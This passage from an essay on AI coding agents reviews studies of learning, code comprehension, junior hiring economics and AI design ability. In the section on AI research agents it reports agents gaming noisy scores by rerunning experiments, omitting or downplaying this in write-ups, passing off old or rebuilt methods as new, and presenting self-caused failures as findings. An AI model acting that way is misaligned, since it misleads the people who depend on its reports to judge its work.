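| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
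| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as the group without AI and took no longer. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that one way of using AI causes better learning.

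The experiment is good evidence that AI can slow learning, but only over a short period. The session took about an hour, and participants took the quiz minutes after coding. They had no reason to expect to use Trio again, and Shen and Tamkin had asked them to work as fast as they could. Nobody had to design anything larger than a function. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger effect from coding agents, which require even less of the user than a chat assistant. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

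### Understanding a program one has just made

Two later experiments examined how well people know code they have just produced with AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Because both groups had AI help, the experiment does not show what would happen without it.

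The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own program, without seeing it except for short extracts:

| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
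| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap was in recognising one's own code, where guessing would give 50%. That task tests memory more than understanding, and the agent group had more to remember because their JavaScript files were about 50% longer on average. The gap in knowing what a part is for is more worrying. But the agent group did as well as the other group at predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably the skill a designer most needs. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, though both groups got about a quarter of them wrong.

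The students then had 20 minutes to add three features with only the restricted chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from better code raised the agent group's scores by about 18 percentage points, and that weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. These estimates are correlational, but they suggest why a team might not notice the loss of understanding while the agent's code is good.

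Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared each person with themselves. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java function by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted bugs in all three, using a ready-made solution for the third, and asked participants to find them:

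| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per bug found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People therefore knew their AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the bugs they found in their own function and 34% of those in the AI-assisted one. People who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the assistant's code took longer on each bug.

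For programs this small, using AI saved more time than it lost. Writing the function took about 25 minutes by hand and 15 with AI, while the later search for bugs took 30 seconds longer after using AI. But participants missed an average of 0.8 of the four bugs after using AI, compared with about 0.5 after writing by hand. That difference could matter far more than the time saved if one of the missed bugs charged customers twice.

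The experiment's limits could have skewed its result in either direction. The assistant was a fairly weak model that failed one of the three tasks every time the researchers gave it only the task description, so participants probably had to think harder about its code than they would about a current agent's. On the other hand, the tasks didn't require anyone to understand how dozens of functions fit together, and several participants expected the difference to grow in work that does. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, but with only 21 people it could easily have missed a moderate one.

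### How comprehension debt builds up

In a working team, the gap can grow over months. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations that build software engineering agents, and surveyed another 80. Most of those interviewed also used agents for their own coding every day. Their accounts suggest how comprehension debt accumulates:

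1. A developer gives an agent a request that is still vague, and the agent turns one reading of it into a large amount of plausible code before the developer has decided what they want.
2. The code arrives faster than people can read it. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up.
3. The code is hard to read anyway. Agents add more conditions to functions that are already long, or leave an old version next to the new one, so that a reader has to understand both.
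4. The program works, so the team puts off understanding it and builds the next feature on top.

Lyu and colleagues use the term for what a team knowingly puts off understanding. One interviewee knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-written code but felt they had to carry on. Debt can also build up unnoticed, according to a review that Oertel and colleagues cite.

One interviewee, with more than 16 years in the industry, had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted over 100,000 lines. They said that when you later want to reorganise such code, you have no way to begin. Someone with that much experience presumably still knew how to design software, but design skill is of limited use to people who don't know the program they are redesigning.

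Some teams give the maintenance back to the agent and rely on tests to catch mistakes, an approach that 54% of the survey's respondents rated as effective. It leaves the debt in place and works only while the agent can repair its own code. Another idea, which 67% rated as effective, is to keep the specification and tests and regenerate the code when it needs to change. More respondents, 84%, approved of writing down recurring project knowledge as instructions for the agent. The interviews do not show how large the debt was or how much it slowed anyone down.

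### Whether experienced developers lose their skill

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) defines skill decay as losing an acquired skill by rarely or never using it. To measure it in software, researchers would have to test developers without AI, let them delegate work to AI for months or years, and then test them without it again. Shen and Tamkin's experiment and the two later ones each finished within a single session, so none of them did this.

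Developers' own impressions are weak evidence of whether their skills are declining. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 28% felt that their skills were eroding. According to the study of writers, professionals may not notice their own decline and often play it down. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time, but it too recorded their perceptions. The engineers' work shifted modestly towards verification, which changes what they practise but doesn't show that they got worse at anything.

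Oertel and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from another field, a study in which habitual use of satellite navigation harmed people's spatial memory. But drivers who follow directions stop navigating, whereas developers who delegate routine coding would still make design decisions every day, perhaps more than before. The ability to write code unaided would probably fade first. Design skill would follow only if it depends on feedback from coding, and the evidence doesn't establish whether it does.

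Latif and colleagues' survey contains a hint that Bainbridge's worry about later generations applies to software. Among developers with up to seven years' experience, between 10% and 13% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Among those with eight years or more, at least half said they did. The more experienced group learned to program before coding agents existed, which may explain the difference. But they may also have more responsible jobs, and younger developers may become more careful with age. If careful supervision depends on earlier programming practice, it matters a great deal whether companies still hire and train beginners.

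### Other ways to learn design

Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people can use AI and still learn if they ask it to explain things. Mehra and colleagues have built a prototype to encourage such learning. It follows a coding agent's reasoning, picks out a concept the developer seems not to know, and asks a question about it. If the answer is poor, it offers a short lesson. In their example, an agent changes how a program retries failed payment messages, and the tool asks the developer to explain the idea behind the change. The developer can answer later or ignore the question. Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested whether anyone learns from the tool.

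Motivation may be a bigger obstacle than tools. The students who used Balepur and colleagues' agent knew they understood their code less well and still preferred the agent. One of Bainbridge's remedies, having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, does not depend on people's curiosity. A software team could likewise write some features by hand. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' interviewees already did something similar by avoiding AI for hobby projects or when learning something new.

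People might also learn design by reviewing code. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, the seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while the six who sometimes let changes through by typing the next request averaged 62%. But the careful reviewers also knew more about web programming at the start, and they still scored lower than the average chatbot user. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI users came closest to the others in reading code and fell furthest behind in debugging. Reviewing may therefore maintain the ability to follow a program better than the ability to work out why it fails.

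The most encouraging evidence comes from Latif and colleagues, who watched 14 developers build an application with their own AI tools and then asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code went straight to the right file, while three who had neither written nor read it could not find it. But two developers who had typed almost nothing were just as quick as those who had written the code. Their teams had instructed the agent from the start to organise code in a way they already knew. Two people are far too few to settle the matter, but their experience fits the proposal that people who choose a design and make the agent follow it can find their way around code they didn't write. They do need to know the design well first.

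Running a system also teaches design. If a customer received both the goods and a refund, the shop's staff would learn a lot about the hourly transfer to the warehouse, regardless of who wrote the code. Much of what makes a design good or bad becomes clear only when the program is under load or has to change, so this experience could teach more about design than typing code does. But it takes months to acquire, and a developer who asks an agent to diagnose every failure may miss most of it.

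Finally, developers who build more programs might learn as much in total even if they learn less from each one. If quiz scores measure how much people learn from a task, a developer who scores 50% instead of 67% would need to do about a third more tasks to learn as much. The four who delegated everything scored 39%, so they would need to do about 70% more. They were fast enough to do only about 18% more in the same time, but a current agent could let them do several times as many. This estimate favors AI because it assumes that learning adds up from one task to the next, and someone who skips the same concept in ten projects still hasn't learned it. Developers probably also learn more from designing one program and having to keep changing it for a year than from building ten prototypes that nobody looks at again.

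### What compilers took away

Programmers once wrote in assembly language, a notation for a machine's individual instructions. Compilers made that unnecessary for most of them, and people went on designing software, including much larger systems. Programmers distrusted compilers at first and wanted to check the machine code, but most later stopped looking at it. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees expects the same to happen with AI. Another, with 44 years of experience, thought that only the choice of abstractions, languages and tools had really changed in that time.

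Some skills that seemed essential to a profession have turned out not to be. That is a good reason not to worry if developers forget the exact syntax of a library call. Whether it is also a reason not to worry about design skill depends on what kind of decisions the tool takes over.

A compiler decides details such as which processor register holds a number. The programmer still chooses the data structures, divides the program into functions and decides how to handle failures. Programmers who gave up assembly therefore kept practising design every day, in languages that made the design easier to see. A coding agent can also make these design decisions. When Hashimoto's tool produced code that mixed things he wanted separate, it was making a kind of decision that no compiler had made for him.

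Programmers could also forget assembly because they rarely had to go back to it. When a compiled program misbehaves, the mistake is nearly always in the source code, which the programmer can read. Agents are less predictable, as Servile argued when she rejected the comparison. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees got different results from the same agent and model on different runs, and a provider's model update could change an agent's behaviour when their team had changed nothing. People who supervise agents have to check the generated code much more often than people who use a compiler have to check the assembly.

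Agents would work more like compilers if teams regenerated code from a specification. Programmers keep their source code and can recreate the machine code from it at any time, while teams that use agents usually keep the generated code and maintain it. If the shop kept only its specification and tests, an agent could rebuild the cancellation feature each time the rules changed, and nobody would need to know the old code. But the rebuilt versions could differ on anything the specification left out, such as discounts. Whoever writes the specification would need to know which details matter, and most people who know this today learned it by writing programs.

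## Who is hired and trained when the routine work goes

Most people who can design software learned how on the job. A new developer usually starts with small, well-defined tasks, such as fixing a known bug or adding a field to a form. This work is useful to the employer, and a senior colleague corrects it. After some years they can decide what to build and how to organise it. If AI agents do the small tasks, employers lose their main reason to hire someone who can't yet do the larger ones.

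### How routine work pays for training

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* argues that juniors do routine work and learn in the same hours. In a profession that charges by the hour, a junior could cover the cost of their own training by billing 2,000 hours a year. If AI does that work, the firm has to pay for the training outright and may never get the money back. Design skill is useful to any software company, so another company can wait until the firm has trained someone for five years and then offer them a higher salary.

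Suppose a firm spends $250,000 in salary and senior colleagues' time to train a junior developer for two years, and the junior does $260,000 worth of routine work in that time. The firm gains $10,000 even if the junior leaves right afterwards. If agents cut the value of the junior's work to $150,000, the firm loses $100,000 unless the junior stays and accepts less than a rival would pay. The training may still be worth far more than $100,000 to the junior and to later employers. But juniors rarely have enough money to cover the loss themselves, lenders can't take a skill as collateral, and rivals have no reason to contribute. Each firm therefore does best by hiring people trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, there will be no newly trained people to hire.

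The damage from hiring fewer juniors would take years to appear. Suppose that developers need five years to become senior and then work as seniors for another 30. If the industry halves its intake of juniors today, the number of seniors stays the same for five years, then falls each year by about 1.7% of the original number. After 15 years, there are about 17% fewer seniors. Rising pay for seniors would encourage firms and juniors to invest in training again, but the extra juniors would still need five years to become senior.

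### When training stops being profitable

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when a firm would still train people. Their two main assumptions are that a junior can't afford to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later (Kellogg Insight, 2026). The firm therefore trains juniors in exchange for their work, and it teaches slowly because a junior who has learned everything can leave.

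A simplified version shows how this works. A junior works without pay and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. A fully trained developer produces $100,000 of work a year, and both sides discount the future at 20% a year. A junior facing a long wait will stay only if they can't yet earn much elsewhere, so longer training has to begin with less teaching, and the junior's early work is worth less. If training lasts *T* years, the junior's work is worth this much to the firm at the outset:

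value = *T* × $100,000 × e^(−0.2*T*)

The value is highest when *T* is five years. In that case, the junior starts with enough skill to produce about $37,000 a year ($100,000/e, where e is about 2.718).

Suppose AI does all work below a certain level of skill for almost nothing. If that level is under $37,000 a year, the firm loses nothing, because it would have taught the junior that much at the start anyway. Above $37,000, the firm has to give away more knowledge before the junior is useful, which leaves less to exchange for the junior's work. A later version of *Training in the Age of AI* expresses this as the expertise leverage ratio, the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

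| Trained developer's yearly output | AI does work worth up to | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $37,000 | 2.7 | 5 years | $184,000 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $173,000 |
| $100,000 | $80,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $89,000 |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 5 years | $368,000 |

In the last row, AI also doubles trained developers' productivity. Juniors then have more to gain from finishing their training, and the firm earns more from them. Rayo calls this "a race between the two" effects of AI, since one reduces the profit from training and the other increases it.

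If teaching a junior costs $100,000 in senior colleagues' time, the firm stops training in the third row. Real junior developers also earn salaries, often good ones, so firms probably make much less from them than these figures suggest. A smaller loss of routine work could therefore be enough to stop firms from training them. Which row describes software depends on how good agents are and how much they help experienced people, and may differ between companies.

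### Young workers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the largest study of who has lost out so far. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

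Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others, so the difference came from hiring.

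Software developers belong to the most exposed group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study's results every month, shows large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest, and growth for older ones. In the first version of the study, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Sivan.

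One would expect this pattern if agents were doing juniors' work. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to AI rather than work on them with it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

### Interest rates, overhiring and offshoring

Software companies had other reasons to stop hiring juniors. According to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025), the investment firm SignalFire attributes much of the decline to the end of low interest rates. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists also blamed interest rates. Companies hired too many people between 2020 and 2022 and then had to cut back. From 2022, American companies could no longer immediately deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable income. Remote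 work may also have made it easier to move jobs abroad and harder to train beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested most of these explanations. In their main comparison, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap barely changed when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or, in a similar sample, when they left out all computer occupations. Among jobs that can't be done remotely, young workers also fared worse in the more exposed ones, so offshoring and remote work can't explain the whole gap.

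These tests are more convincing for the whole economy than for software. Leaving out computer jobs shows that something other than a slump in technology affected young office workers, but not that the slump had little effect on young developers. The tests also don't show that offshoring had little effect on young developers, because programming is among the easiest jobs to do from another country.

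The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline in software jobs. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. State of AI cites Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, who observed in April 2026 that postings for entry-level coding jobs had been declining for six or seven years, while demand for senior engineers held steady. With the fullest set of controls, the declines in occupations exposed to AI become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford lab thinks other causes probably explain the earlier declines. Agents that could take over whole programming tasks came even later.

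However, the gap kept widening until mid-2026, after interest rates had begun to fall. Overhiring doesn't fully explain the decline either. SignalFire (2025) reports that startups' hiring of new graduates was more than 30% below its level in 2019, before the boom, whereas a correction for overhiring would have brought it back to about that level. AI has probably contributed more to the recent part of the decline than to its beginning.

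Two other results make the size of the gap uncertain. The gap halves, from 18 points to 9, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Something else could have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI could be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gap is similar in both sources, at 21 and 23 points.

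### Studies that find little effect

Other researchers have found no effect on employment. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory found that workers in jobs that people use Claude to automate had no larger rise in unemployment than other workers. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found slower wage growth in the ones where people used AI most, but no detectable change in employment. Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment at firms that had adopted agents.

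These findings don't rule out a serious problem for beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the payroll data, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among the young workers in those two groups lowers total employment by about 0.8%, which a study of all ages can easily miss. Unemployment figures also omit graduates who can't find a programming job and work in a shop instead.

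A more direct test compares junior and senior jobs at firms that adopt AI and firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who used résumés and job postings and found that fewer people were entering junior roles. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been planning to hire fewer beginners.

### Junior hiring at Anthropic

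Anthropic has reported that juniors have made up a smaller share of its technical hires as its use of agents has grown (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, 2026). Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff, according to figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Job postings for juniors have fallen especially sharply since December 2025, the month after Opus 4.5 came out.

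The number of juniors can rise even as their share falls. Anthropic tripled in size, and if its technical staff tripled too, a group of 100 with 21 juniors would have grown to 300 with 42. The company may therefore employ twice as many juniors as before while giving them a much smaller share of its new jobs than it once would have.

In the study, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise in a particular field. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, infers that they trust agents with the well-defined tasks juniors used to get, but not yet with a senior engineer's decisions. He points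 out that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes the change to higher "returns on intuition". As The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports, experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work, so their ideas produce more than they used to.

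In Garicano and Rayo's model, higher returns on experience are a reason to train more people. Anthropic may be hiring experienced people instead because it is rich and famous enough to recruit engineers who were trained elsewhere, like company B in the earlier example. This makes sense for Anthropic, but it can't work for most software companies at once.

Hiring at one fast-growing AI company is also a poor guide to hiring at a bank or a hospital. A company that triples in size may want people who need little supervision, whether or not it uses AI. Anthropic also benefits if people believe its product can do engineers' work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian report in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. There is some sign of the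 same change elsewhere. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which researchers heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring.

### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to bring back formal apprenticeships, in which a firm could pay juniors less while they learn or ask them to repay part of the cost if they leave early. In the example where the firm loses $100,000, either could make training worthwhile again, but low pay would exclude people without savings or family support, and a large repayment could trap someone in a bad job. A government could instead charge every software company a levy and return the money to those that train beginners. This would deal most directly with poaching, because company B would have to pay its share, but it would be hard to tell real training from ordinary work relabelled as training.

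Companies could also change their interviews to test judgement and autonomy directly. Hochstein wonders whether Anthropic will do this, and suspects that for now it tries to infer these qualities from its usual coding and design interviews. An interviewer could give a candidate the shop's refund code with its passing tests and see whether they ask about discounts. This would help firms find beginners who already have good judgement, but somebody would still have to teach the others.

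A more ambitious idea is to train juniors in specification and checking from the start. A new developer at the shop might spend a morning at the warehouse, write down what should happen to orders already there, and look for cases that the agent's tests miss. Review is already a bottleneck in many teams, so this work could be valuable enough to pay for the training. But subtle faults are hard to find even for experienced reviewers, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the people who learned with AI were weakest at debugging. Juniors would probably still need to write and repair some code by hand, even when an agent could do it faster.

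Junior engineers would also need time with senior colleagues. Some of Anthropic's engineers say mentoring has become rarer because people now take their questions to Claude first, and one said junior colleagues ask for help less often. A company that hires juniors but leaves them to learn from an agent may not get the senior engineers it expects. Anthropic has set up an early-warning system and a way to move staff to other roles, but its study concludes that measures by individual companies are not enough to solve the wider decline in entry-level work.

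None of these remedies seems to have had a proper trial with coding agents. A large company could run one by randomly assigning new junior developers to different kinds of training, such as mostly writing code or mostly checking it. Later, it would give them all the same unfamiliar system to redesign without help. The trial would take several years and rivals could use the results for free, so companies have as little reason to fund it as they have to fund the training.

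## Whether design remains the part that AI does badly

Training people to design software makes sense only if employers will still need them to do it. The proposal to divide the work assumes that conceptual work will stay hard for AI. Brooks argued that this work is the hardest part of software for people, but what is hard for people isn't necessarily hard for machines. People find it much easier to recognise a friend than to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and for most of the history of computing the reverse was true of machines.

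### Brooker's argument about feedback

In *What's Easy Now?* (2026), Marc Brooker, the Amazon engineer who discussed deriving tests from specifications, predicts that tasks will eventually be easy for agents if they can get accurate feedback on them, and hard if they can't. He compares an agent to an electronic circuit. An amplifier with a multiplier in its feedback loop can compute square roots, although neither component can do so alone. Similarly, a model that often makes mistakes can produce correct code if it keeps getting feedback on them from a compiler and tests.

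Brooker expects a storage system about the size of RocksDB, a program that many databases use to keep data on disk, to be an easier problem for AI than a website in the long run. A model that writes code in one go would get closer to success with the website, but only people can judge whether a website is easy to use, and they are slow and inconsistent. A storage system has a fairly simple specification: the commands it accepts, what must never happen (such as losing data it has confirmed) and what must eventually happen (such as answering every request). Tools can check all of this, so an agent can keep improving the code without a person. Brooker does not extend this prediction to much larger systems such as PostgreSQL.

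The accuracy of the feedback matters as much as its speed. Suppose that a share *g* of an agent's attempts are good, and that it repeats the task until a check accepts the result. If the check accepts every good attempt and also a share *f* of the bad ones, then

share of accepted results that are good = *g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*)

If 20% of attempts are good (*g* = 20%), a test suite that accepts 1% of bad attempts yields a good result 96% of the time, after about five attempts. A hurried reviewer who accepts 30% of bad attempts gets a good result only 45% of the time. Allowing more attempts does not help, because the agent stops at the first one the reviewer accepts.

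If Brooker is right, the boundary between human and AI work won't follow the line between design and implementation:

| Task | Kind of work | Source of feedback | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a database query faster | Implementation | A speed test | Seconds |
| Choosing how a storage system arranges data on disk | Design | Speed and crash tests | Minutes or hours |
| Writing code in which several processes share data | Implementation | Corrupted data, if anyone notices | Perhaps months |
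| Dividing an order system into parts | Design | How hard later changes turn out to be | Months or years |
| Deciding how late customers can cancel | Specification | Complaints and the cost of returns | Weeks |

Agents should then become good at arranging data on disk, which is a design decision, but may stay unreliable at writing concurrent code (code for processes that share data). Brooker says that agents are currently weak at concurrent code, and that they are also weak at architecture (the overall organisation of a program) because people judge it on an "I know it when I see it" basis.

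Teams can sometimes speed up slow feedback. Before the shop commits to a design for its order system, it could have agents add three likely features to each of two candidate designs and see which needed fewer changes. This would once have taken weeks. However, it tests only the features somebody thought of. Chip designers already do something similar, using simulators to estimate a chip's performance before anyone builds it. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) uses simulators to test agents on hardware design, and treats improving a design through feedback and judging what to try as two abilities to test.

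Brooker's argument is a prediction, and he works on AI agents at a company that sells a specification tool. He may also overstate the problem with websites, since a busy site can show two versions to thousands of visitors and count how many buy something on each. An agent could then learn which version sells more, but not whether customers felt tricked into buying.

### Agents as researchers

Some of the best recent evidence on open-ended judgement comes from AI research rather than ordinary software. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a better way to train a model. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had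 seen this method.

By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, and Owen's full report puts its figure at 2%.

This is a problem for the simplest version of Brooker's argument, because the agents had a numerical score to improve. But each attempt required training a model, and nearly identical runs could score differently. Both agents exploited this variation by repeating runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its repeats. Both write-ups also made old ideas sound new, so a person would have had to check everything.

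Besides lacking ideas, the agents could not reliably make the right idea work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method during training, and they still fell short of it. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of AI credits and money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

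The agents repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found some of their early ideas similar to their own. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents treated serious objections much like minor ones and responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with more than half their credits unspent.

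Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on AI progress, which could have influenced the study. But the team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

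Newer models show a similar pattern in office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

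### How far research resembles software design

Researchers and software designers both choose among several plausible approaches before they know which will work. They have to recognise dead ends, and they often learn much later whether they chose well. Kirgis and colleagues' agents added caveats to a weak paper, much as agents in SlopCodeBench kept adding branches to a function that needed a new structure.

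But these studies probably make AI look worse at design than it is, because a research paper has to contain something new and most software doesn't. Thousands of companies have already built something like the shop's order system. A model can draw on those examples, and a competent copy would satisfy the shop. Most software designers would also fail to meet the standard of a conference paper. The studies' most relevant finding for software is that agents commit to an approach too early and rarely reconsider it.

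The results may also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful in AI research are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Hong and colleagues had to drop basic chart-making from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try.

### Agents that gather requirements and draft designs

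There is much less evidence on software design. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 0.92% of studies of language models in software engineering concerned design. *ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that most benchmarks test whether code is correct. Knowledge of design is easier to test, and *SAKE* (2026) does so with 2,154 multiple-choice questions. According to the paper, however, this does not measure the quality of decisions about a real system.

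AI can already do part of the work that precedes design. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes a tool that analysed 12 interviews with people in cybersecurity. It scored 84.4% at extracting the needs they stated, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented needs. It also suggested needs that nobody had stated, and experts thought 75% of these would usefully save time or automate work. Conducting the interview seems harder. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) cites a test in which six mainstream models, chatting freely, often struggled to uncover needs that people had not mentioned.

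Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested design directly in *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation*. They gave models the requirements of 68 student and open-source projects and asked for a diagram of each system's main parts and the connections between them. The models found between 67% and 85% of the parts in the projects' own diagrams, depending on the model and tools. They were much worse at connections, where the best score was 0.18 out of 1.

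Several designs can satisfy the same requirements, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a different diagram isn't necessarily worse. They examined 233 connections that the models had missed and found that 28% could not be worked out from the requirements. An AI judge that rated the designs on their merits gave GPT-5's designs 3.4 out of 5 for how plausible their structures were, but only 2.6 for how clearly each part served a requirement. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the strongest models tested, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

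Agents tend not to propose much structure unless asked. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 built the same system from a list of features alone and from the list plus a description of the architecture. With the list alone, all three runs produced a working system with every feature, but in a flat structure where everything shared one data store. Adding the description raised the average overall score from 5.08 to 8.42.

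That comparison is weaker evidence of poor design than it appears. The largest differences were in how well the code followed the intended architecture and its rules, which the agent without the description had never seen. A flat structure may also be the right choice for a small program. The code quality score is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 7.33 to 9.00. Nobody asked the agent to propose and compare designs first, so the test shows what it does by default, not the best it can do.

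Better models may not fix these habits. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which more capable models tended to write more bloated code whose parts depended more on each other, even with detailed prompts. In another study it cites, agents' test pass rate fell by 27 percentage points as tasks included more structural rules. A third, however, found no change in the number of common architectural faults after Java projects adopted agents. People may have corrected the agents' designs, or the designs may have been no worse than people's own.

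### An algorithm that people had thought impossible

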